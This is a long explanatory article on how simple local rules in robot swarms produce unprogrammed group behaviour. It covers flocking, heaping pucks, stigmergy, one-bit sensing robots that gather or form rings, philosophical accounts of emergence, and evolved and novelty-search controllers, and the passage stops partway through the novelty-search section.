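# Unprogrammed group strategies in robot swarms: how simple local rules produce behaviour nobody specified

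## Robot swarms, local rules and what "nobody specified" means

A robot swarm is a group of robots with no leader or central computer, in which each robot acts on what it senses nearby and on its interactions with its neighbours. Engineers borrowed the idea from ant colonies, fish schools and bird flocks, where no single animal appears to be in charge. Swarms are appealing in practice because losing any one robot doesn't stop the rest. They are difficult to design because the designer writes instructions for a single robot, but the result is the behaviour of the whole group. Sometimes the robots together do something that nobody's instructions describe, such as pushing objects into heaps, moving in a ring or surrounding a target.

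Drone light shows are usually not swarms, though they look like them. According to *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), formation methods that come with guarantees typically use the positions of all the drones to plan each one's place and path centrally. Each drone then flies its own path. The plan goes out of date as soon as a drone crashes, and a crashed drone sends no notice. The same paper describes an alternative in which every drone decides from local information. Drones claim places in the picture with a digital version of ant pheromone, a mark that fades unless its owner renews it, so a crashed drone's claim lapses. This method has no central planner, but a person still specifies the picture, so a group can be a true swarm and still do exactly what someone specified.

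Centrally planned robot teams and pure swarms are also less clearly separate than they used to be. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) describes centrally planned teams as prone to failure when their radio channels saturate, and pure swarms as hard to verify to the standard needed for industrial certification. Some newer systems combine the two by letting robots elect a temporary "brain" robot to supervise part of the group.

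### Three rules that make a flock

A local rule, or controller, maps what a robot senses to how it moves. The most influential local rules came from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock without scripting a path for every bird, which he thought tedious and hard to edit. He programmed one simulated bird, a "boid", and ran many copies of it. Each boid has three aims, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. Later writers, including Jond (2025) in *A Minimal Model for Emergent Collective Behaviors in Autonomous Robotic Multi-Agent Systems*, call these aims separation, alignment and cohesion.

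Separation steers a boid away from any other that is too near, using only their positions. Alignment depends only on velocities. It preserves the gaps that separation has opened, because two boids flying the same way at the same speed will not collide soon. Cohesion steers a boid toward the average position of its neighbours. Deep inside the flock, the neighbours lie on all sides, so their average position is close to the boid's own and the pull almost vanishes. At the edge, the neighbours all lie to one side and the pull is strong.

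A boid's three aims can require opposite turns. An early version averaged them, which worked well enough in open air, but opposite turns could cancel out and leave a boid flying on into an obstacle. Reynolds then limited each boid's total acceleration, allotting it to the most urgent aim first and to the others only if any was left.

The restriction to nearby flockmates mattered as much as the aims themselves. In the finished model, a boid responds only to flockmates inside a sphere around it, and less to the more distant ones. In an earlier version, Reynolds had every boid steer toward the centre of the whole flock, which made a scattered flock converge on one point all at once. With the local version, a flock can divide round an obstacle even though no rule specifies this, because a boid that still has close neighbours does not react when the rest turn away.

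Flocking is a group behaviour, a pattern defined by measurements of the whole group, such as a shared heading. In self-organisation, members produce such a pattern by interacting with each other, without outside instruction. Reynolds' flocks were not always purely self-organised, because he could give every boid the same target when a scene required the flock to arrive on cue.

Robots now run rules derived from these. In *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026), every robot runs the same controller, which reads the light around the robot, picks a point to head for, and applies flocking rules and limits on how close the robot may come to others. The robots also send their predicted paths to their neighbours. This controller is far more complex than a boid's, but it is still a local rule because no central node coordinates the group.

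### Where rules come from

Reynolds wrote his rules by hand. Two other methods leave the search for a rule to a computer.

To produce an evolved rule, the designer writes a fitness function, a formula that scores how well a group of robots did a task. A program tests a population of random controllers, keeps the best scorers, copies them with small random changes and tests again, often for hundreds of generations. A learned rule comes from reinforcement learning. Robots act and receive a reward, a number that is higher when they do better by the designer's measure, and an algorithm shifts the rule toward the actions that brought more reward. In both methods the designer decides what counts as success but leaves the movements open, so robots can score well without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a fitness function that counts only metres driven will score a robot going round in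 circles as highly as one that drives the same distance exploring a building.

Both methods usually need a great many trials, so designers run most of them in simulation, which may leave out problems such as wheel slip and sensor failure. The reality gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on real robots. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) say that behaviours found in virtual environments are extremely difficult to transfer to physical machines, which they attribute to the chaotic nature of these systems. This is a general judgement, and they report no experiment of their own on it.

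### Three things "unprogrammed" can mean

Someone who calls a swarm's behaviour unprogrammed may mean that no robot's code contains it, that the designer did not want it, or that nobody predicted it. A behaviour can fit one of these descriptions but not another.

Twelve cleaning robots work in a sports hall at night. Each drives straight ahead and turns in a random direction at a wall. If its forward sensor picks up another robot within a metre, it stops until the way is clear. Sooner or later two robots meet head on. Each waits for the other, so neither moves again. A third robot whose path runs into the pair stops behind them, then a fourth, and by morning most of the twelve stand in a clump, although the code contains no instruction to gather.

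Suppose four owners have the same robots running the same code. The first wanted clean floors and never thought about head-on meetings, so for her the clump is both unwanted and unforeseen. The second also wanted clean floors, but his engineer had worked through the two-robot case on paper and warned him. The third chose this rule because she wanted the robots to collect in one place overnight and could see that they would. The fourth had always wanted his robots to park together so that one trolley could charge them all, but he didn't know this rule would make them do it. The clump follows from the robots and their code in all four cases. Whether it was wanted and whether it was foreseen depend on the people involved, and either can be true without the other.

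Unspecified behaviour is group behaviour that no robot's rule contains, even if someone wanted or expected it. Reynolds' flocking was unspecified, although producing it was the purpose of his simulation. He also wrote of "unexpected, pleasant surprises", and of annoyances that lost their charm as deadlines approached. These surprises did not come from chance, because his simulation was deterministic once the starting positions were fixed, and he could repeat any run exactly.

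### Weak emergence

A program with no randomness can still surprise the person who wrote it. How this happens is a question about emergence, the relation between a whole and parts that lack some of its properties. Much of the current vocabulary comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau, whose *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* distinguishes three kinds of emergence.

Nominal emergence is the least demanding kind, requiring only that the whole have a kind of property that its parts could not have. For example, a circle has a shape but its points do not, so being a circle is nominally emergent. Bedau calls this property merely "resultant", because anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can immediately deduce the circle. Strong emergence is the most demanding kind, because it requires the whole to have causal powers that the parts and their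 interactions could not explain. Bedau grants that strong emergence is possible but finds no evidence that it plays any role in contemporary science. Explaining a robot swarm doesn't require it either, since code, sensors and physics account for every movement.

Weak emergence lies between the two. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines it as behaviour of the whole that follows completely from the parts and their starting conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule to the state of every part, then to the new states, and so on. Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off debris, and there is no simple way to tell from the rule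 whether it will grow for ever. Running the game shows that growth stops after 1,103 steps.

Bedau compares this with a game in which a dead cell comes alive as soon as it has a live neighbour and then never dies. The cells interact here too, but we can tell without running the game that a single live cell will produce a steadily growing square. Interaction alone is therefore not enough for weak emergence.

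Bedau means the definition strictly. Behaviour meets it only if no shorter derivation exists, including one nobody has found, so a calculator of any speed would still have to go step by step. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records an objection by Wilson (2013) and others that a definition based on what can be derived describes the limits of knowledge rather than anything in the world. The strict test is also seldom usable for real robots, because it is very hard to prove that no short cut exists. Bedau does allow for degrees, and an engineer can apply a looser one to a swarm, which covers behaviour that has a short cut in principle but that people must simulate in practice.

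### Six robots on a circle

Vega and Nowzari provide a way to tell whether a group is flocking or circling, which the work above does not. They start with trajectories, the position of every robot at every moment, and reduce them to markers, single numbers such as average speed that summarise the whole group. They define a group behaviour as a region of marker values. The group shows the behaviour while its markers lie inside the region, and the markers can leave the region later.

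The paper's running example has six robots spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1 and moving along it at speed 1. At time *t* a robot that started at angle *θ* is at the point (cos(*θ* + *t*), sin(*θ* + *t*)). (The paper prints starting angles 30 degrees apart, which would put all six robots on one half of the circle. Even spacing needs 60 degrees.) The group is milling, that is, moving round a common centre, if it meets two conditions. Its average speed must be above zero, and here it is 1. Its "circliness" must be zero. This is the distance from the group's centre to the farthest robot minus the distance to the nearest, divided by the distance to the nearest, which here is (1 − 1)/1 = 0.

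The same record can be tested for other behaviours. Aggregation, or huddling, requires a compactness of zero, where compactness is 1 minus the share of the group's outline that the robots' bodies fill. If each robot had a radius of 0.1, the six bodies would cover an area of about 0.19 within an outline of about 2.6. Compactness would then be roughly 0.93, so the group is not huddling. Diffusion requires every robot to be equally far from its nearest neighbour. On this circle that distance is always 1, so the robots are milling and diffusing at the same time.

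Under this scheme, a ring of robots flying straight ahead in formation would count as milling, because at any single moment it also has a speed above zero and perfect circliness. A working definition therefore needs a third marker for rotation. It also can't require exact zeros, because no physical robot attains them. When Vega and Nowzari start a simulation from random positions, circliness crosses a threshold into the milling region after about 100 seconds. Anyone measuring real robots has to choose such a threshold, and if it is too loose, other behaviours will be counted as milling.

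Vega and Nowzari argue that we cannot tell from the trajectories whether the circle is emergent, because four different mechanisms would produce the same ones. The six "robots" may be points on one turning wheel, in which case there is a single object and no emergence. They may be separate bodies with no control over their motion, carried round by a current like the more than 75,000 rubber ducks in Chicago's annual river derby. They may be robots whose only sensor detects whether another robot is in view, and which turn one way if it is and the other way if it is not. Or each robot may have a controller that someone designed to produce a circle, using the robot's position relative to a central target and to its neighbours.

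Vega and Nowzari class the drifting bodies as nominal emergence and both kinds of responsive robot as weak emergence. They borrow these terms from Bedau but use a different test, which is whether one robot's motion depends on the others', not whether the behaviour can be derived only by simulation. The game of the growing square would be weakly emergent by their formal definition and resultant by his. If someone proved exactly what circle the one-bit robots must form, Bedau's strict definition would imply that the circle had never been weakly emergent, while its classification under Vega and Nowzari's definition would not change.

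Vega and Nowzari also list criteria for a swarm: more than one robot, similar robots, a recognisable group behaviour, agency (each robot acts on what it senses), local interaction, and no leader or outside control. The drone show fails on agency and outside control. Of the four circles, only the one with the one-bit sensors passes. The robots with the purpose-built controller fail because, according to Vega and Nowzari, they are aware of the actions that create the circle. That verdict is hard to accept, because nothing central directs those robots and awareness is a strange thing to attribute to a steering formula. It is simpler to call them a swarm whose group behaviour somebody specified.

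### Does it depend on who is looking?

Vega and Nowzari conclude from the four circles that "swarm" and "emergence" are ultimately subjective. Two people with different knowledge can watch the same robots and disagree about whether anything emerged.

Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, had defended a more objective view. He defines an observation's scope as the set of components it covers, and its resolution as the finest difference it can register. A property is emergent if it is present in a description of wider scope or coarser resolution and absent from the narrower or finer one. If only resolution differs, he thinks the emergence is a limitation of the observer, because the fine description already contains everything in the coarse one. If scope differs, the emergence is at least partly a feature of the world. His example is a Möbius strip assembled from triangles.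 The strip has one side, but removing any triangle leaves a surface with two, whatever an observer knows. Even spacing among six robots is similar, because no robot has it alone. *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) builds on this definition to study recorded trajectories of physical swarms.

Ryan's account also covers the drone show. If a controller assembles a group from a blueprint that already contains the pattern, then the pattern emerged in the controller, and the group only reproduces it at a larger scale.

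Vega and Nowzari could object that the drifting bodies and the one-bit robots look the same at the same scope and resolution, and differ only in their hidden workings. This shows that footage cannot settle the matter, but there may still be a right answer. An observer who takes drifting ducks for a swarm has made a mistake, and picking up a duck would correct it. The workings of starlings may stay hidden, but somebody can usually read a robot's code, or at least open the machine and test it. Whether a group behaviour is unspecified therefore has an answer, even if two onlookers disagree. Whether it was foreseen does depend on the observer, since one person may have foreseen what another did not.

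Four questions keep these matters apart, and each of the cases below answers them.

1. Where did the rule come from: did someone write it, did selection produce it, or did the robots learn it?
2. Did the designers want the group behaviour? Being pleased with it afterwards is not the same thing.
3. Did they foresee it, whether by reasoning, by simulation or from earlier experiments?
4. Did it hold up on real robots, and did it do any harm there?

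## Robots that heap blocks without a rule for heaping

Ants of some species carry their dead out of the nest and leave them in piles. In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues showed that such piles form without a plan if an ant is more likely to drop a corpse where other corpses lie. Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994), in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, tried to get the same result from robots. They put one to five robots in a square arena 2.5 metres wide, with 81 pucks in a regular grid, and let the robots run until all the pucks lay in one heap.

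### Push, and let go at three

Each robot has a wheel on either side and a C-shaped gripper in front, which pushes pucks along the floor. Two infrared sensors detect walls and other robots but miss the pucks, which are only 2.5 centimetres high. A switch closes when the gripper pushes three or more pucks at once. The complete rule has three parts, in order of priority:

1. If the infrared sensors detect an obstacle, turn away from it on the spot through a random angle, keeping any pucks in the gripper.
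2. Otherwise, if the switch closes, reverse for one second, which leaves the pucks behind, and then turn through a random angle.
3. Otherwise, drive straight ahead.

The robots exchange no messages and have no information about their position. The second part of the rule makes groups of three likely, but it doesn't specify larger heaps, because the switch closes the same way for three pucks as for fifty.

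Every ten minutes the experimenters stopped the robots, recorded the heaps and restarted them. By the first stop the robots had swept most of the single pucks into small clusters. After that they could only knock a puck or two off the edge of one cluster and carry them to another. Some clusters grew quickly, until two or three large ones remained. The last and longest stage ended with a single heap, which Beckers and colleagues wrote was "to our initial surprise". The robots had no sensor that could distinguish a large heap from a small one, yet pucks kept moving from the small heaps to the large.

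### Why large heaps grow at the expense of small ones

Their explanation is geometrical. Because the robots turn through random angles, their paths are roughly random straight lines across the arena. When a robot meets a heap, the result depends on how squarely it hits the heap and how many pucks it is already pushing.

A robot with an empty gripper can only take pucks from the heap. If it hits the heap squarely, the switch closes and the robot backs off without changing the heap. If it glances off the edge, it carries away one or two pucks. A robot with two pucks can only add to the heap, because any contact brings a third puck into the gripper and closes the switch. A robot with one puck takes another if it glances off the edge and leaves its own if it hits further in.

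The strip along a heap's edge where a glancing hit removes a puck is only slightly narrower on large heaps than on small ones. The part where a hit adds pucks gets wider as the heap's radius grows. Large heaps therefore gain pucks faster than small ones and lose them no faster.

Suppose two heaps remain, one of 16 pucks and one of 64. The larger covers four times the area, so its radius is twice as great, say 18 centimetres against 9. Suppose also that a robot removes one puck whenever its path cuts a heap within 3 centimetres of the edge. This strip is the same width on both heaps, so they lose pucks equally often, and of every 14 pucks removed, 7 come from each. A robot carrying one puck leaves it wherever its path crosses the rest of a heap, which is 12 centimetres wide on the small heap (18 minus 3 on either side) and 30 centimetres wide on the large one. The 14 pucks therefore come back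 in the ratio 12 to 30, with 4 going to the small heap and 10 to the large, so the heaps now hold 13 and 67.

The small heap is also a smaller target now, so it gets back about 3.5 of the next 14 pucks on average and shrinks faster than before. This is positive feedback, in which a change makes further change in the same direction more likely. Two equal heaps would exchange pucks evenly until chance gave one a few extra.

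The example leaves out robots carrying two pucks, which also strike the large heap more often. Like the analysis by Beckers and colleagues, it treats a robot as a line. The real gripper is 17 centimetres wide, which makes both heaps easier to hit and weakens the effect. With that width, the small heap would get back a little over 5 of its first 7 pucks, so it would still shrink but more slowly.

In the recorded runs, the largest heap stayed the largest once it held more than about 25 pucks. The geometry is enough to predict that one heap will eventually remain, so this outcome hardly counts as weakly emergent on Bedau's strict definition, even though it surprised the people who built the robots. The geometry is not enough to predict where the heap will be, which can only be found by following the robots turn by turn.

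### The heap as a signal

This kind of coordination, in which animals or robots change their surroundings and later react to those changes, is called stigmergy. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named it in 1959, from Greek words for "goad" and "work", when he described how termites build with mud balls that carry a little pheromone. The termites drop the first balls at random, but each ball makes other termites more likely to drop theirs nearby, so columns form.

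The robots leave no pheromone, but a robot that adds a puck to a heap changes the heap's outline, and so changes the chance that the next robot to pass will add or remove one. The next robot may be the same one, so a single robot can finish the task alone. Beckers and colleagues compare the arena to a memory outside the robots. A radio message about where to put pucks would require a sender that knew locations and a receiver that was free to listen and able to remember. The heap requires neither, because it stays in place until a robot runs into it. The robots never detect that they have finished, and they keep knocking pucks off the final heap and bringing them back.

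Over three runs with each group size, the average time to a single heap fell as the group grew from one robot to three, then rose with four and five. To find out why, Beckers and colleagues counted meetings between robots over 20 minutes. A fourth robot brought just over 100 additional meetings. Each occupied two robots for about 4 seconds, so 100 of them used up more than 13 of the 20 minutes of work that the fourth robot could add. Meetings could also damage heaps, because avoiding an obstacle has priority over dropping pucks, and two robots that turned away from each other beside a heap could scatter it.

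The team also tried to choose the heap's location by placing a saucer on the floor as a seed. Three robots gathered the pucks round it in 126 minutes, slightly longer than the three-robot average without a seed. In a test with a large plate set against the saucer, the plate lay on top of a heap containing most of the pucks after 300 minutes, and the robots were gradually shifting the saucer towards the heap. Beckers and colleagues had deliberately skipped simulation and doubted that it would have produced either effect.

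### Blocks in a blind spot

The "Didabots" of Maris and te Boekhorst (1996) heaped blocks without a gripper switch. *Exploiting Physical Constraints* attributes the heaps to "behavioral error" in its subtitle. Each robot had two infrared sensors that measured the distance to nearby objects, and its only rule was to avoid obstacles. The blocks were no wider than the gap between the sensors, so a robot did not detect a block straight ahead and pushed it along. When another block came within range of one of the sensors, the robot turned away and left the first block beside the second.

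From there the feedback works much as it does with the pucks, since a larger heap is more likely to come within range of a sensor and make a robot turn away. Blocks that ended up against a wall counted as lost. Maris and te Boekhorst saw no clustering with a single robot. The blind-spot mechanism doesn't seem to require a second robot, so meetings between robots may have contributed to the clustering.

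The position of the sensors matters as much here as the program. With a third sensor in the middle, or with the two sensors closer together than the width of a block, the same instruction would make a robot turn away from every block, and no blocks would be moved. Heaping pucks also depends on where the sensors are mounted, because robots with infrared sensors low enough to detect the pucks would avoid them. Someone who read only the program would see obstacle avoidance and have no reason to expect heaps.

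### Robot ants that build in projected light

In these experiments the heap is both what the robots build and the signal that guides them. *Robotectonics* (Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan, 2026) separates the two by using light as the signal. Its robotic ants, or "RAnts", from Harvard and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drive on a translucent screen lit by a projector. A webcam tracks the robots, and a computer brightens a spot 2.5 centimetres wide at each robot's position. The brightness *c* at a point changes at a rate of 0.1 − 0.02*c* per second while a robot covers it and −0.02*c* after the robot leaves, so a trail loses half its brightness in about 35 seconds. The light stands in for pheromone, and the team calls it "photormone".

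Each RAnt has two light sensors one centimetre apart, an infrared sensor that detects objects up to 3 centimetres ahead, and a magnet that picks up small plastic cylinders. Two parameters control its behaviour:

- The cooperation parameter *C* runs from 0 to 1 and sets how the robot steers. At 1 the robot steers only by the difference in brightness between its two sensors, and at 0 it wanders at random. In between, it mixes the two in proportion.
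- The deposition rate *K* runs from −1 to 1 and sets what the robot does with blocks. Its size governs how reliably the robot picks them up, and its sign decides where. At *K* = 1 (with *C* = 1) the robot picks up blocks where the light is below a low threshold and drops them where it is above a high one. At *K* = −1 it picks them up in bright places and drops them in dim ones.

The light must also become brighter in one place than elsewhere, or the robots will have no particular place to build. This happens because a robot that follows light also follows the trail of light it leaves. If it turns sharply enough, it curls back onto its own trail, brightens it and keeps circling. Giardina and colleagues call this the trapping instability. Some ants circle on their own pheromone trail in the same way until they die of exhaustion.

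Whether a robot falls into such a trap depends on its gain, which is how sharply it turns for a given difference in brightness. Several robots in one place lay down more light, so each needs less gain to be trapped. *Collective phototactic robotectonics* (Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives the gain that *n* robots need as about 1/*n* of what one robot needs. If the gain is between a fifth and a quarter of what one robot needs, five robots will be trapped but four will not. The team chose a gain that allows traps to form with five or more robots. A site therefore begins where enough robots happen to converge, although none of them counts its neighbours. Robots that attract each other show a similar threshold effect, clumping together once the attraction passes a critical strength.

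The trapped robots keep their patch bright, which attracts other robots, and those carrying blocks drop them there. To test this, Giardina and colleagues placed 200 blocks along the walls of a 67 by 56 centimetre arena and lit only a smaller area inside it, so robots must have moved any blocks found there. They ran five trials of up to ten minutes at each of five values of *C*, with *K* fixed at 1. At low values of *C* the robots left scattered clusters, while at high values they gathered, built faster and produced one large round heap.

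The robots needed both the steering and the thresholds to do this. When the team removed the thresholds, the robots dropped blocks at random, many of them near the edge. With thresholds but no steering by light, they very slowly made small, nearly round clusters.

To get the robots to dismantle, the team set *K* to −1 and stacked the blocks seven layers deep along one wall. The robots tunnelled through to the wall together. A mathematical model that replaces individual robots and blocks with densities also switches between building and dismantling when the sign of *K* changes. With the real robots, however, the team started the tunnel by projecting a small spot of light at the edge of the blocks, because the light might otherwise have built up where there was nothing to dig. Building and dismantling were also separate experiments with different settings in the robots' code, so the trials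 did not show that a group could change task "on the fly", as claimed.

A video accompanying the 2022 version also shows someone rearranging the blocks outside the lit area by hand during a run to keep the supply even. Each robot reacts only to the light beneath it, but one computer controls the light for all of them. The computer doesn't steer the robots, so the rule is still local, but if the camera failed, every trail would too. Robots working outdoors would have to lay their own marks.

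### Surprise, error and tuning

People wrote the rules by hand in all three cases. Beckers and colleagues wanted a single heap and planned to keep adjusting the robots until they got one. They expected some clustering because they had copied the idea from ants, but they didn't foresee that the large heaps would merge into one, and they worked out why afterwards. The Didabots' heaps were a by-product of an avoidance rule. It is fair to call the heaps an error if the rule was meant to keep robots off the blocks, but once someone exploits them, they are a wanted result. Giardina and colleagues wanted heaps and calculated in advance what would start them.

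A designer who knows how the gain depends on the number of robots can tell when a group will be too small to start building. Beckers and colleagues had to find their best group size by experiment. But the model leaves out crowding. In the simulations behind the trapping result, robots pass through one another, whereas on the real screen they have to steer round each other and the blocks. Giardina and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect the speed and robustness of building where robots or blocks are dense. Crowding of this kind slowed the groups of four and five in 1994.

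All three heaping behaviours appeared on physical robots, so none had to carry over from simulation to hardware. The harm was limited to scattered heaps and blocks lost against the wall. Breakdowns did little harm to the puck-pushing robots' work either. A robot that stopped became another obstacle, and the others soon collected whatever it had been carrying.

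## Robots with one bit of sensing that form circles

The heaping robots used several sensors each, but robots can form group patterns with less. Each needs one forward-facing sensor that reports whether another robot is in view, and a rule made of four numbers. Two of the numbers are the speed and turning rate for when no robot is in view, and the other two are the speed and turning rate for when one is. If *h* is the sensor's reading, 1 for a robot in view and 0 for none, the rule is:

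- (*v*, *ω*) = (*v*₀, *ω*₀) if *h* = 0
- (*v*, *ω*) = (*v*₁, *ω*₁) if *h* = 1

Here *v* is the speed, negative in reverse, and *ω* is the turning rate, positive for left turns. The robot has no memory, does no arithmetic and sends no messages. At a constant speed and turning rate, it drives in a circle whose radius is the speed divided by the turning rate. Its pivot is the centre of the circle it drives when no other robot is in view.

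### A rule that gathers robots

In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (2014), Gauci, Chen and colleagues looked for four wheel speeds that would gather robots into one cluster. They used e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7.4 centimetres across. Each wheel could have one of 21 speeds, from full reverse to full forward, for each of the two sensor readings, which gives 21⁴ = 194,481 rules. They ran 100 three-minute simulations of each rule, each starting with ten scattered robots, and scored the rule by how far apart the robots stayed, giving later moments more weight.

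Under the best rule, an e-puck with no other robot in view drives backwards clockwise around a circle of radius 14.45 centimetres, taking about 8.4 seconds a lap. When another robot is in view, it spins clockwise on the spot, so the rule never drives a robot towards one it can see.

The robots gather because spinning moves the pivot, which lies to the robot's left. When the robot turns right on the spot, everything on its left swings forward, so the pivot moves towards the robot in view. Once the view is clear, the robot starts reversing round the new pivot. Gauci and colleagues worked out the gain for a moving robot and a stationary one. If *d* is the distance from the pivot to the stationary robot, *R* the radius of the circle and *r* the radius of the stationary robot, each sighting changes *d* to *d*′, where

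*d*′² = *d*² − 4*Rr*.

For two e-pucks, 4*Rr* is about 214 square centimetres. From a starting distance of 50 centimetres, the first sighting brings the pivot to 47.8 centimetres. The robots can touch once the distance falls to 21.85 centimetres, which takes ten sightings, or at most about 84 seconds at one sighting a lap.

Gauci and colleagues had no proof for larger groups, but 100 simulated robots formed a single cluster in all 100 runs. In 30 experiments with 40 real e-pucks, 98.6% of the robots ended up in one cluster.

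They were surprised that rules that drive a robot straight at whatever it sees scored poorly. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, describe a case that helps explain this. When two such robots meet head on, each keeps the other in view, so they keep pushing against each other and never look for the rest of the group.

Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) showed in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* that the winning rule can also jam, with any number of robots above three. Two robots standing back to back, each with no other robot in view, reverse into each other and get stuck. If the whole group starts in such pairs (with one group of three if the number is odd), it never gathers. According to Daymude and colleagues, real e-pucks don't stay jammed because their wheels slip and their bodies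 push past one another. In their simulations, a few wrong sensor readings did little harm, but many kept the robots from gathering in the time allowed.

Steinberg and Solovey then proved that no choice of the four numbers gathers swarms of every size from every starting position. They sorted all possible rules into 36 types and, for each type, found a starting arrangement from which the robots fail to gather. The proof assumes no slipping and no sensor errors. They also simulated one of these arrangements, a ring of robots around a trapped one, with slipping and uneven wheel speeds, and in many runs the robots still failed to gather.

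They also found a gap in the 2014 proof for two robots. The proof assumed that two robots would always meet once their circles were close enough, but both can drive backwards around the same circle forever without either seeing the other. The 2014 rule failed in 4.24% of 10,000 simulated starts with two robots.

### The same four numbers, other patterns

Steinberg and Solovey proposed a replacement rule for two robots. Each robot turns on the spot until it sees the other, then drives straight forward. They proved that this always brings the two together. Changing the sign of one number, so that the robots drive backwards, makes the rule scatter a group instead. Each robot then turns until it sees another, backs away until it loses sight of it, and turns again.

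Gauci and colleagues proved that no rule of this kind can guarantee gathering if the sensor has a limited range, because robots can permanently lose contact with each other. The dispersal rule, however, needs a limited range, since two robots facing each other with unlimited sensors would back away forever.

With a third choice of numbers, the robots can form a ring. Each robot always drives forward at the same speed, turning left when it sees another robot and right when it doesn't.

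| Group behaviour | No robot in view | Robot in view | (*v*₀, *ω*₀, *v*₁, *ω*₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering (2014 rule) | Reverse round a circle | Spin on the spot | (−10.9 cm/s, −0.75 rad/s, 0, −5.02 rad/s) |
| Dispersal | Turn on the spot | Reverse in a straight line | (0, *ω*, −*v*, 0) |
| Milling | Drive forward, turning right | Drive forward, turning left | (*v*, −*ω*, *v*, *ω*) |

### Eight robots on a ring

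Suppose eight robots are evenly spaced on a ring and driving clockwise round it. Seen from the centre, neighbours are 360/8 = 45 degrees apart. Each robot's heading is a tangent to the ring, and the line to the robot ahead is a chord. The angle between a tangent and a chord is half the angle the chord spans at the centre, so the robot ahead lies 22.5 degrees to the right of the heading, and the next one along lies 45 degrees to the right. For *N* robots, the robot ahead lies 180/*N* degrees to the right.

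Each robot now has a sensor that points straight ahead and covers a cone. If the cone reaches 20 degrees to either side, it misses the robot ahead, so every robot has a clear view and turns right at the same rate, and the ring continues. If the cone reaches 25 degrees, the robot ahead is in view and the rule turns each robot left, out of the ring. The ring then widens, at least until the neighbours are beyond the sensor's range.

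The sensor also helps to space the robots. With a 20-degree half-angle, a robot that gains on the one ahead sees it when the gap, measured at the centre of the circle, falls from 45 degrees to 40. It then turns left, takes a longer path and drops back. With a 5-degree half-angle, it wouldn't react until the gap fell to 10 degrees, so all eight robots could bunch on one side of the circle. An even ring therefore needs a half-angle a little below 180/*N* degrees.

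This reasoning fits the simulations in *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2026), which looks for the conditions under which a known rule produces a known pattern. The researchers varied the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of the sensor, ran each combination ten times, and charted how often the pattern appeared. They call these charts phase diagrams, after the ones that show when water is ice, liquid or vapour. Milling occupies only a narrow band on the chart of robot number against sensor width. Dispersal (they call the evenly spaced kind diffusion) also depends on those two quantities, but it appeared at every speed and turning rate they tried.

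Vega and colleagues tested both patterns on TurboPis, wheeled robots about 19 centimetres long whose cameras detect green balls mounted on the other robots. The camera sees 25 degrees to either side of the direction of travel. Six robots milled as intended. Simulation predicted that seven would too, but their circle slowly broke up. In a circle of six, the robot ahead is 30 degrees off the direction of travel, 5 degrees outside the camera's view. With seven it is 25.7 degrees off, less than one degree outside, so a slightly crooked camera could bring it into view. Vega and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it is compatible with their explanation that the robots had imperfections the simulator left out.

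For robots that sense along a thin beam instead of a cone, the width of the robot ahead matters. In a ring of eight robots, the beam passes the centre of the robot ahead at a distance of 1 − cos 45°, or about 0.29, times the ring's radius. It hits that robot if the ring's radius is less than about 3.4 times a robot's own radius. If the ring shrinks below this size, its robots turn outwards, so it can't collapse.

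The geometry describes a ring that already exists. It is much harder to tell, without simulating the robots, whether they will form one from a given starting arrangement. If they begin too far apart, each can circle alone indefinitely, and if they begin too close, they collide.

### One goal, two strategies

Gauci and colleagues scored every rule against one goal. Eleven years earlier, Trianni, Groß and colleagues had evolved rules for the same goal in *Evolving Aggregation Behaviors in a Swarm of Robots*. Their simulated robots could sense more, with eight infrared sensors and three directional microphones, and each gave out a constant tone that others could hear up to 50 centimetres away. Each rule was a small neural network that turned sensor readings into wheel speeds.

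The fitness function measured how close five robots were to their common centre at the end of each trial. In each generation the program tested 40 sets of weights and made five altered copies of each of the best eight. Trianni and colleagues ran 100 generations and repeated the process ten times from different random starting points.

All ten repetitions ended with high scores, but the evolved rules fell into two classes. Some produced tight clusters in which the robots hardly moved, and others produced loose clusters that moved around the arena. The tight clusters scored higher because robots that touch are as close as possible to their centre, but this strategy worked well only for groups of about five. Pairs of robots soon broke up while clusters of three or more held together, so with five robots only one cluster could last. With 10 or 20 robots, several clusters formed and the robots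 stayed in the nearest one. The loose clusters kept moving until they met and merged, so that strategy worked in groups of up to 20.

Every trial used five robots, so the fitness function couldn't measure this advantage. Choosing the rule with the highest score would have meant choosing the one that failed in larger groups. Trianni and colleagues didn't test either strategy on physical robots.

### Searching for difference

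Novelty search has no goal and scores a rule by how much its behaviour differs from the behaviours the search has already produced. A program reduces each behaviour to a list of numbers, stores the lists in an archive, and scores a new behaviour by its average distance from the most similar entries. Behaviours that scored well early on score lower as similar ones accumulate, so the search has to keep finding different ones.

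The result depends on which numbers describe a behaviour. Researchers had previously chosen these measurements by hand, such as average speed and how widely the robots were scattered. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network to describe videos of a swarm. They simulated 6,000 random four-number rules with eight robots and kept three small greyscale frames from the second half of each run. They made two altered copies of each video by cropping and rotating it, then trained the network, without labelled videos, to give the two copies similar descriptions and different videos different ones.

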